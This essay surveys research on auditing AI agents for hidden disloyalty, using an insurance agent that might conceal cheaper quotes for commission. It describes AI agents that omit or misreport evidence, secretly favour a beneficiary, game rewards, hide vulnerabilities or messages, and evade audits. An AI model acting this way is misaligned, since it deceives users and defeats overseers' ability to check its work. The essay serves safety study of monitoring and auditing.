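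Averaging does not cancel biases that all point the same way. If every insurer pays commission as a share of the price, every agent gains from selling more expensive policies, so any average of the agents' interests also favors them. The theorem also assumes that the user knows how each model will conduct a conversation and responds in the best possible way, which is a lot to expect of the weaker party. In another version, the user tries all the models and keeps the one that serves them best, but a user who cannot see what a model left out will struggle to tell which one that is.

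*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to many users with different preferences if suppliers can tailor their models to each user. If each supplier has to offer everyone the same model, the same condition allows equilibria in which users learn nothing useful from the models.

### Reading silence as bad news

A principal with no rival agent to consult can still draw conclusions from what the agent doesn't say. Economists have long studied advisers who never lie but choose what to mention. *Strategic Argumentation* includes the example of a financial adviser who always recommends the fund that pays him a commission.

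Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more when the buyer purchases more. He can report or conceal each fact but cannot misstate it, for example because the buyer can test the product.

In a simple version, the product has a quality score from 1 to 10, and the salesman can prove the score. A salesman whose product scores 10 will do so. A buyer who hears nothing can conclude that the score is at most 9, so a salesman with a 9 does better by proving it than by being taken for something lower. The same reasoning applies to an 8, a 7 and so on, until only a salesman with a 1 has no reason to speak. Economists call this unravelling. The buyer should therefore assume that a silent salesman has a 1, and the salesman can do no better than prove his score.

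Milgrom's proof covers any number of facts, and he credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. The salesman can always report everything, so whatever he reports instead must leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy makes estimates that are right on average, and so does a buyer who hears everything. The first buyer's estimates are never lower than the second's and have the same average, so the two sets must be identical, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing facts.

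This result holds even if the salesman is disloyal, provided the buyer knows which way the salesman wants to sway the decision. A homeowner could use the same reasoning by asking the agent for all 400 quotations. If any were missing, the owner would assume that one of those was better than the recommendation. If the set was complete, a simple program could sort the offers by price.

Milgrom points out that the underlying assumption is strong. The buyer must be able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". An owner who knows there are 400 quotations can count how many the agent reported, but usually only the agent knows the total.

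He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, say five. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the five most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. A person with a much more capable agent is in a similar position. Five good facts would be strong evidence for a policy if the agent knew only six, but an agent that knows 1,000 facts about each policy on the market can find five good ones for almost any of them.

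### When the agent may have had nothing to tell

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold forecasts that would affect the share price when disclosing them wouldn't harm the business. In one of his explanations, investors don't know whether a manager has any information. A manager who has none can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and investors can't tell the two apart.

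Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman (2023), in *With a Grain of Salt*, set out the result precisely. An informed manager reveals the company's value if it is above a certain threshold and withholds it otherwise. After silence, investors value the company at

The expected value when a manager stays silent is the chance that a silent manager is informed times the average value below the threshold, plus the chance that a silent manager is uninformed times the average value overall.

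The threshold is the value at which the manager gains nothing by choosing disclosure over silence, because investors who hear nothing put the company at its true value. Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the manager has a 75 per cent chance of being informed. The threshold is then 33⅓. A quarter of the time the manager is silent because there is nothing to tell, and another quarter because the value is below 33⅓. The company is worth 50 on average in the first case and 16⅔ in the second. The two cases are equally likely, so investors who hear nothing value the company at 33⅓. A manager who knows it is worth only 10 therefore gains by staying silent.

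The threshold falls as investors become more certain that the manager is informed, and is about 9 when they are 99 per cent certain. This seems to favour a principal with a superhuman agent, because the principal can be almost sure that the agent found whatever there was to find. For example, an agent that can search the entire market in a minute would be hard to believe if it said it hadn't noticed a cheaper policy.

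But the owner does not know whether there was anything better to find. An honest agent that found nothing better than $1,240 makes the same report as a disloyal one that is hiding the $1,150 quotation, and the honest agent cannot prove that it is hiding nothing. The owner therefore faces the problem Dye described, even without doubting the agent's ability. If the owner believes that there is a 30 per cent chance that a better offer exists, and that the agent would hide it, then hearing of none leaves that chance unchanged. The owner could threaten to reject any recommendation unless the agent produces a better offer, but there is a 70 per cent chance that none exists, in which case no agent could meet the demand.

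The problem is worse when the principal knows less about the field. Someone who buys insurance every year has some idea of what a thorough search should find. A company that asks an agent to design a new drug may have no idea, and the more the agent's ability exceeds the company's, the less the company can tell about what the agent might have left out.

The agent can also understate how far it searched. In an example from *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), someone whose trading record includes poor returns can pretend to have a shorter record. An insurance agent could likewise hand over 250 of its 400 quotations and claim to have collected no more. It could also avoid learning that a cheaper policy exists. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies a speaker who initially knows no more than the listener and decides in private what to find out. An agent that never asks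 the cheapest insurer for a price can truthfully report that it knows of no policy cheaper than the one it recommends.

Once unravelling fails, the adviser's loyalty matters again. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that when each party is unsure what the other knows, the listener does strictly better with a more loyal adviser in some equilibria. It also finds that without this uncertainty, disclosure does not depend directly on how much the two disagree.

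A principal can partly restore Milgrom's case by finding out how much evidence the agent has. An independent company could handle the agent's requests to insurers and give the owner a count of the replies. If the count is 400 and the agent shows 250, the owner again has good reason to assume the worst about the other 150. The count does not cover insurers that the agent never approached, but the owner could check the log to see which ones it did approach and ask about any large insurer that was missing.

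### Choosing among answers that all pass

An owner can settle for a policy that meets a list of requirements instead of the best one, but the agent can then choose any policy that passes. In the earlier example, 120 policies pass. AISI's 2025 post *Unexploitable search* calls the choices that a task leaves open "free parameters" and proposes a way to stop an agent from using them to pursue its own goals.

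The post concerns tasks such as coding and research advice, where many answers are correct. An AI system could choose correct answers that contain openings for a later attack or messages hidden for other systems. It could also give sound advice about experiments while consistently omitting what the researchers have overlooked.

AISI's idea is to make the choice random in the ways that matter, so that no hidden aim can influence it. Rewarding randomness isn't enough, because a model that writes code can vary its variable names and still include the same vulnerability every time. Cryptographers sometimes force randomness by requiring that a hash of the answer begin with a certain number of zeros. Finding an answer whose hash begins with 10 binary zeros takes about 1,000 attempts. But code has so many free parameters that the hash might need to begin with thousands of zeros, and no system could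 ever find such an answer.

The proposal instead has two AI systems, Alice and Bob, play a game:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice gives her answer to the task.
3. If Bob's test does not label the answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and that his test does not label evil.

Suppose Alice always recommends a policy from the insurer that pays her supplier a commission. Bob can choose the test "comes from that insurer" and then produce another policy that meets the requirements equally well, so Alice loses. Bob can exploit any predictable preference with a test like this. With unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is to choose uniformly at random among all the high-scoring answers. If 6 of the 120 acceptable policies pay a $60 commission, she recommends one of those 5 per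 cent of the time, and the supplier's average gain falls from $60 to $3.

Nobody has to know Alice's hidden aim, which is an advantage over rules against particular kinds of favouritism. But a random choice is only neutral, and a loyal agent would do better. If one of the 120 policies suits the owner much better than the others in a way that the requirements don't capture, Alice has only a 1 in 120 chance of recommending it.

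The safety guarantee is also modest. AISI assumes that every bad answer has a good one near it that scores about as well, such as the same program without the vulnerability. This implies that at least half of Alice's answers are good. That might be acceptable for insurance, where the requirements already exclude the worst outcomes, but it would not be for code that controls a power station. The post limits its aims to low-stakes tasks, where no single failure is catastrophic.

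With unlimited computing power, the game's equilibrium is no better than what a perfect reward for randomness would achieve, according to the post. The hope is that the game will work better for real systems, because Bob can use tests that can be described in a short prompt. Favouring one insurer can be described briefly but an arbitrary renaming of variables cannot, so Alice would have to randomise only over differences that might matter. AISI says it is unclear how well the game works with limited computing power and limited data. Alice and Bob might also collude if they share a hidden aim.

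One commenter doubts that the approach can work, arguing that if Bob can test for harmful answers, he can also reverse the test to label harmless ones. An Alice who was always harmless would then lose, so the game would push her to give harmful answers some of the time. A defender of the post replies that harmful answers are rare among those that score well, so an Alice who is nearly always harmless is already close to the random strategy. The defender also distinguishes a weaker goal, stopping Alice from serving the same hidden aim across tasks, from the stronger goal of preventing harmful answers altogether, and concedes that for hidden vulnerabilities in code, the assumptions behind the stronger goal probably fail.

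The same commenter would rather keep the AI system's output close to what a careful person would have written, by penalising continuations that such a person would be unlikely to write. This directly discourages strange answers instead of spreading them out. The objection from the post's side is that this method needs a supply of human examples and limits the system to roughly human ability, which defeats the purpose if the principal wants more than a person could do.

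They also discuss testing the game by training a model to write vulnerable code, then having it play the game and measuring whether the rate of vulnerabilities returns to normal.

### Small losses across many people

For one homeowner, saving $90 a year is hardly worth a day of checking. But if the same agent costs 10 million owners $90 each, they lose $900 million a year in total and the supplier collects $600 million in commission, even though each owner could be right not to check.

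Having so many owners also makes checking affordable. Suppose a regulator picks 1,000 owners at random and spends $1,000 on each, gathering quotations independently and asking the owner to compare the best of them with the agent's choice. The audit costs $1 million, or 10 cents for each of the 10 million owners. It cannot prove that any one recommendation was the best, but it can estimate the average loss, and an average loss of $90 would be easy to detect. The regulator should pick the cases only after the agent has made its recommendations, so that the agent cannot take extra care over those cases.

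An auditor can also look for patterns in an agent's recommendations without getting new quotations. If 5 per cent of the acceptable policies pay the supplier commission, an agent that chose at random among all the acceptable policies would recommend about 50 commission-paying policies in 1,000 cases. It would recommend 80 or more in fewer than one in 10,000 audits. An agent that recommended 80 might have a good reason, since the insurers that pay commission might also offer better cover, but the supplier would have to explain it.

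Averages help only when there are many similar cases and the agent treats them alike. If the agent favours its supplier in one case in 100,000, the auditor's sample will miss it 99 per cent of the time. An owner who uses an agent to sell a family business does so only once, and no statistics would show that the agent had left out a better buyer.

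## Can an agent's motives be put as claims that someone could check?

An audit can show that an agent recommends commission-paying policies unusually often, but not why. With a human broker, the homeowner would ask what the broker was trying to do. The lawyers who disagree about whether loyalty depends on motive can assume that people have motives, but it is less clear what "motive" means for a machine. It could mean how the agent tends to choose, what inside its network drives the choice, or what its developer's training rewarded, and each meaning gives a different claim to check.

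| Meaning of "motive" | Claim to check | Evidence | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition across situations | In every situation of a given kind, the agent would recommend the same policy if a different insurer paid the commission | Its choices in tests and in real use | Anyone who can use the agent can test it, but the supplier holds the records of real use |
| An internal objective | Nothing in the network that represents the commission affects the recommendation | The network's internal calculations | The supplier, or an auditor with access to the network |
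| What training rewarded | Training never gave the agent a higher score for earning commission | The training data, the scoring rules and the records of the training run | The supplier, or an auditor with access to the records |

An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a developer trains an agent to imitate experienced human brokers who favoured the insurers that paid them commission. The scoring rules never mention commission, and the network may contain nothing that represents it, but the agent still steers owners towards the same insurers. Its disposition matters most for predicting what it will recommend next year. The other two claims are mainly evidence about how it would behave in situations that nobody has tested.

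### How the agent would choose in other cases

An auditor can test a disposition without looking inside the agent. They give it the same 400 offers twice, changing only which insurer pays the supplier a commission, and compare the recommendations. If the recommendations shift toward whichever insurer pays, the auditor has evidence of disloyalty that others can confirm by repeating the test. Models often answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor would run each version several times. They may also need the supplier's help, since the agent might get its list of commissions from instructions that customers never see.

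A single pair of cases can reveal disloyalty, but the claim that no such pair exists is universal. Suppose the agent favours its supplier in 1 of every 1,000 situations. One random test misses this with probability 0.999, and 100 independent tests all miss it with probability

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The auditor would need 2,995 tests for a 95 per cent chance of catching the agent at least once. If the agent favoured its supplier in 1 situation in 20, the original 100 tests would miss this less than 1 per cent of the time. Random testing is therefore good at finding broad disloyalty but poor at finding the narrow kind, which can still do a lot of harm. Among 10 million owners, 1 in 1,000 is 10,000 people, and an agent might be disloyal only in the few cases where the most money is at stake.

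An auditor who can guess which situations would reward disloyalty can test those more heavily. This helps with the insurance agent, whose supplier has an obvious interest in commission, but it helps less when nobody knows whom the agent might favour.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the agent will meet, and that the agent behaves the same way when someone is testing it. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how hard it is to distinguish automated audits of coding agents from real use. The audits' average realism score was 4.6 per cent, rising to 32.8 per cent when the researchers gave the auditor instructions, tools and code from real deployments. The more realistic audits did not find significantly more or less cheating, so these models may not have been adjusting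 their behaviour to the tests, though a more capable agent with something to hide would have a reason to do so.

### Secret loyalties

The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* warns about models that secretly favour a particular actor, such as a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. Such a model may act on its loyalty only in certain situations, help the actor only in certain ways, or both.

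In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to have narrow secret loyalties. Auditors who could only question the models rarely found these loyalties.

The position paper nevertheless argues that the threat is tractable, because every secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. Defenders therefore know what kind of goal to look for and can check possible beneficiaries one at a time. An unwanted goal that a model acquires by accident in training is harder to look for, because it could take almost any form.

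The LessWrong post *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority suspects, mostly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if every insider with access to the systems used for training is included. If an auditor tested each suspect in 40 kinds of situation, with 20 conversations for each, the short list would take 20,000 conversations and the long one up to 1.6 million. An automated auditor could clearly manage the short list. But 40 kinds of situation may be far too few, and Lamerton and Roger think that trying every combination would be prohibitively expensive even for a moderately broad set of possibilities.

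Testing whether a model is loyal to a particular person also requires comparisons with other people, because ordinary models sometimes give answers that look loyal. In one of Lamerton and Roger's checks, the auditors already knew the beneficiary and the conditions under which the loyalty appeared. The model showed the behaviour in 18 per cent of responses when the auditors named the true beneficiary, and in 4 to 8 per cent when they named one of four others. That difference is enough to support a suspicion, but a real auditor would first have to discover the beneficiary and the conditions.

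The LessWrong author gives several other reasons for thinking that secret loyalties are easier to deal with than accidental bad goals. One person is unlikely to have corrupted every AI company's models, so a buyer could have models from different companies check each other's work. Cross-checking would fail if one company's models became much better than everyone else's, which the author thinks is more likely than not. Somebody also has to arrange the loyalty, which may leave a trail of messages, and a company that catches the culprit can remove their access. Whoever plants a loyalty will often want to confirm that it worked, so a way to detect it may exist, though the author calls this a weak argument.

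All of these reasons depend on somebody having planned the loyalty. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to look up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, and xAI described this as unintended. Users could observe the behaviour but could not tell from it whether anyone had intended it. Intent matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the supplier again, although the effect on someone relying on the answers is the same either way.

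One reader of the post objects that the idea of loyalty is hard to apply to language models because they lack the continuity that people have. This is a fair objection to the idea that a model carries an allegiance from one conversation to the next, but it does not affect the claim about dispositions. If a model favours the same insurer in thousands of separate conversations, the owners lose money whether or not anything connects those conversations.

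### Looking for an objective inside the network

An auditor with access to the network can look for what produces the choice. When the network processes a request, it computes many numbers called activations, and anyone running it can record them all. The activations are unlabeled, so the auditor has to work out what they represent. Suppose a pattern in them tracks which insurer pays commission. The auditor can alter that pattern while the network is running and see if the recommendation changes. If it does, the auditor has found part of what drives the choice, which is stronger evidence about motive than the recommendation alone.

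Samuel Marks and colleagues designed an auditing game in 2025 to test how well auditors can do this. One team trains a model to have an objective and keep it secret. Other teams, who don't know the objective, then investigate the model with different levels of access. Because the first team knows the objective, it can score the investigators, which is impossible with a model whose objectives nobody knows.

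In one game, the model had a reward-hacking objective, meaning that it aimed for high scores from the process that rated it, even where a high score and a good answer differed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this objective. Lamerton and Roger add that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. Methods that used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler patterns, many of which people can label, could recover the objective.

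Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers had AI agents play it instead. A single agent found the hidden goal 13 per cent of the time, and often failed because it became fixed on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. The agents relied heavily on tools for reading the network's internals and searching its training data. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

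In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent used the internal evidence to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often. It then asked the model for advice on a trip to Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water. The agent needed access to the network to form the guess, but only one ordinary question to test it.

Sheshadri and colleagues found the same difference on a larger scale. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator examined each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58 per cent with the best tool, which used another model to generate varied prompts. They concluded that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis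 but hard to come up with the right one.

One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles disloyalty. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, and none of the tools for reading the network's internals helped. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

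Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Tools that helped with the easier models often made results worse on the harder ones. One tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the models often then admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. A confession is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor can confirm it some other way.

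Other results look better but come from easier problems. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and wrongly accused neither of two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that, in all six runs, ranked first the internal feature for a planted objective, such as promoting a fictional dessert. The researchers compared ordinary conversations with ones in which the objective had already shown itself, and finding such conversations is much of an auditor's task.

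In all these tests, researchers planted the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours also help with those that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because the extra training used to plant them changes only a small part of the network. A bias that an insurance agent picked up over its whole training might not be in one identifiable part of the network.

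### Training a model to report what it knows

An auditor might prefer to ask questions in plain language, such as "Did you find a cheaper equivalent policy?" They could train a second model, called a reporter, to answer by reading the first model's activations. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) examined why this might fail, a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's.

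Their example is a diamond in a room with a camera. One model predicts what the camera will show, and a reporter answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on situations in which they can tell what happened. Two very different reporters would answer all of those training questions correctly:

- A direct translator reports what the first model knows about the diamond.
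- A human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and reports that.

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing an unchanged scene. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. The developer wanted the direct translator, but both reporters got the same score in training. Adding more examples of the same kind does not help, because people can label only the situations they understand. If imitating human beliefs is easier than translating the model's knowledge, training may well favour the human simulator.

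The same could happen with the insurance agent. An auditor searches the market for 1,000 owners and trains the reporter to reveal whether the agent passed over a better policy in each case. A human simulator would have a perfect record on those 1,000 cases, but it would also answer that nothing better existed when the agent had hidden a better policy in a way the auditor's search would have missed.

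In 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of the proposals into families and describes a way each could fail.

Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the camera shows the same picture, while a direct translator's answer also depends on whether the diamond was stolen. But a bad reporter could earn this reward by choosing at random among the answers that fit the picture. Others proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that help another AI system do a task, since random answers wouldn't help. But the reporter could pass information to the other system through its choice of wording, while still telling people what they expected to hear.

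Another family of proposals would penalise a reporter for using too many of the first model's activations, on the theory that a human simulator needs different information from a direct translator. But predicting what a person will believe sometimes takes less information than working out what is true, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but they don't show that it usually would. The Center is looking for a method that works even in the worst case. It gave prizes to proposals that overcame the counterexamples it had already listed, even when its researchers could think of new ones, some of which needed extra pessimistic assumptions. For one family of proposals, the researchers expect a trained system in practice to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

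Experiments give some reason for hope. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews work in which simple formulas, fitted to a model's activations, recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could tell when a formula worked. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model might answer with what it knows or with what a slightly better-informed person would believe, and the two would be hard to tell apart in cases that nobody can check.

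A reliable reporter would help the homeowner more with omissions than with motives. If it revealed the $1,150 offer, the owner could take that policy and would have less need to know why the agent had hidden it. An auditor can also label some cases about omissions by searching the market, but nobody can label cases where the commission influenced the agent unless they planted that influence. An auditor can rewind a model so that it answers each question without knowing what else was asked, but a consistent account of its motives could still be false.

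### What the training records can prove

Claims about training concern events that have already happened, so in principle they are easier to establish than claims about a network's motives. Cryptography can also directly help to establish them, and Chiesa and colleagues review two relevant kinds of proof.

A proof of inference shows that a particular network produced a particular output from a particular input. The supplier can publish a hash of the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and later prove that the network with that hash made the recommendation. Researchers developed such proofs for image-recognition networks in 2021 and for large language models in 2024. A proof of training shows that a particular procedure, run on particular data, produced a particular network. Both can be zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier that a claim is true while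 revealing nothing else, so the supplier need not disclose its parameters or data.

A proof of inference would protect the homeowner from a supplier that has one model audited and gives customers another. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, the author suspects that leading AI companies do not yet reliably prevent such swaps. The author wants companies to prevent them, audit each model and keep a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into its training. The author expects that, without the record, audits will ultimately not be enough against the most serious attacks.

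Auditors need complete records because the training data can contain evidence that they can't get from the model. Lamerton and Roger had another language model read random samples of training conversations and rate how concerning each one was. They did this for three datasets in which planted conversations were progressively rarer. Of the conversations with the highest rating, 5 of 7 were planted in the first dataset, 3 of 5 in the second and 1 of 3 in the third. These numbers are small, and the share of false alarms grew as planted conversations became rarer. But one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation, and it can supply the name that auditors need when they question the model. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attackers might use data that looks innocent.

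A proof of training establishes that nothing outside the recorded data went into the run, which makes that data worth inspecting. The proof does not require anyone to read the data. The supplier can also prove the result of an audit on private data, provided the audit is an ordinary computation. Chiesa and colleagues mention one system that does this for private models and training data, and another that certifies the fairness of a model's decisions. A supplier might use such a proof to show that its scoring formula contained no term for commission.

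The claim "None of these examples encourages disloyalty" is harder to prove because someone has to judge what counts as encouragement. Chiesa and colleagues show that zero-knowledge proofs are impossible for some checks that rely on an outside source, such as human judgment. Signed expert judgments avoid this problem, but the supplier must then show the expert the data.

Even a perfect proof of how an agent was trained would not by itself establish the agent's motive. Suppose the developer rewarded the agent for recommending the best policy in 1,000 cases, and in every case the best policy also paid commission. An agent that learned to look for the best policy and one that learned to look for commission would have earned the same rewards. The proof would confirm the data, the procedure and the resulting network. The two agents would differ only when a customer's best policy paid no commission.

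Training can also have effects that nobody would predict from reading the data. The LessWrong post on secret loyalties describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on examples of insecure code that contained nothing explicit about values. The models went on to endorse violence and assert that AI systems should enslave humans. An auditor who checked every example would have known that the code was insecure, but would have had little reason to expect these statements.

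### Impossible to prove, or just hard to find out?

Someone could conclude from this that an agent's motives can't be proved, even in principle. Any finite set of choices is consistent with more than one motive, so proving that the agent made those choices doesn't establish its motive. People who look inside the network still have to interpret what they find, and a reporter model trained to interpret it for them may output what they already believe.

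This is a good argument against expecting a certificate of loyalty that works like the factors of a large number. Some people use Rice's theorem to take it further, but the theorem does not rule out proofs about a particular program. For example, anyone who can read code can prove that a 20-line program ignores commission if it sorts offers by price and never reads the commission column.

A language model with a maximum input length and fixed parameters has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. But there are far too many to test in practice. A request made up of 100 pieces of text, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms. Size and complexity make claims about a particular agent hard to check, but better methods could make at least some of them easier to check.

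The other conclusion is that motive is an empirical property, like many hidden causes that people investigate successfully. A doctor cannot prove from a fever that a patient has a particular infection, but a blood test and the response to treatment can make the diagnosis nearly certain. An auditor could similarly investigate an agent's motives by combining paired tests of its choices, a study of its network and an inspection of its training data.

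Suppose the auditor begins by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent secretly favours its supplier. Each of the three investigations would miss a disloyal agent half the time and never accuses a loyal one. If all three find nothing and their mistakes are independent, the probability of disloyalty falls to

(0.1 × 0.5³) / (0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9) ≈ 1.4 per cent.

If the three checks always miss the same agents, the second and third add nothing, and the probability falls only to about 5.3 per cent. The true figure is probably in between, since a loyalty narrow enough to escape the paired tests may also leave few traces in the network and the data.

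This second conclusion fits the evidence better. Auditors have found hidden objectives, and several of their methods work for different reasons, so at least some of their mistakes should be independent. But the figure of one half would have to come from tests on planted behaviours, and nobody knows how well it applies to an agent that acquired its bias some other way. An infection can't learn how a blood test works, but a capable agent might learn how auditors work, and so might a person who wants to plant a loyalty in it. Unlike an interactive proof, the estimate offers no guarantee against such opponents.

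The auditor can sometimes avoid estimating a motive by controlling what the agent knows. If an independent company removed the insurers' names and commissions from the 400 offers before the agent saw them, the agent would struggle to favour the insurers that pay its supplier. Anyone could check that these details were removed by looking at what the agent received. But the agent could still recognise an insurer from the details of its policies, and without the names it could no longer warn the owner that a particular insurer is slow to pay claims.
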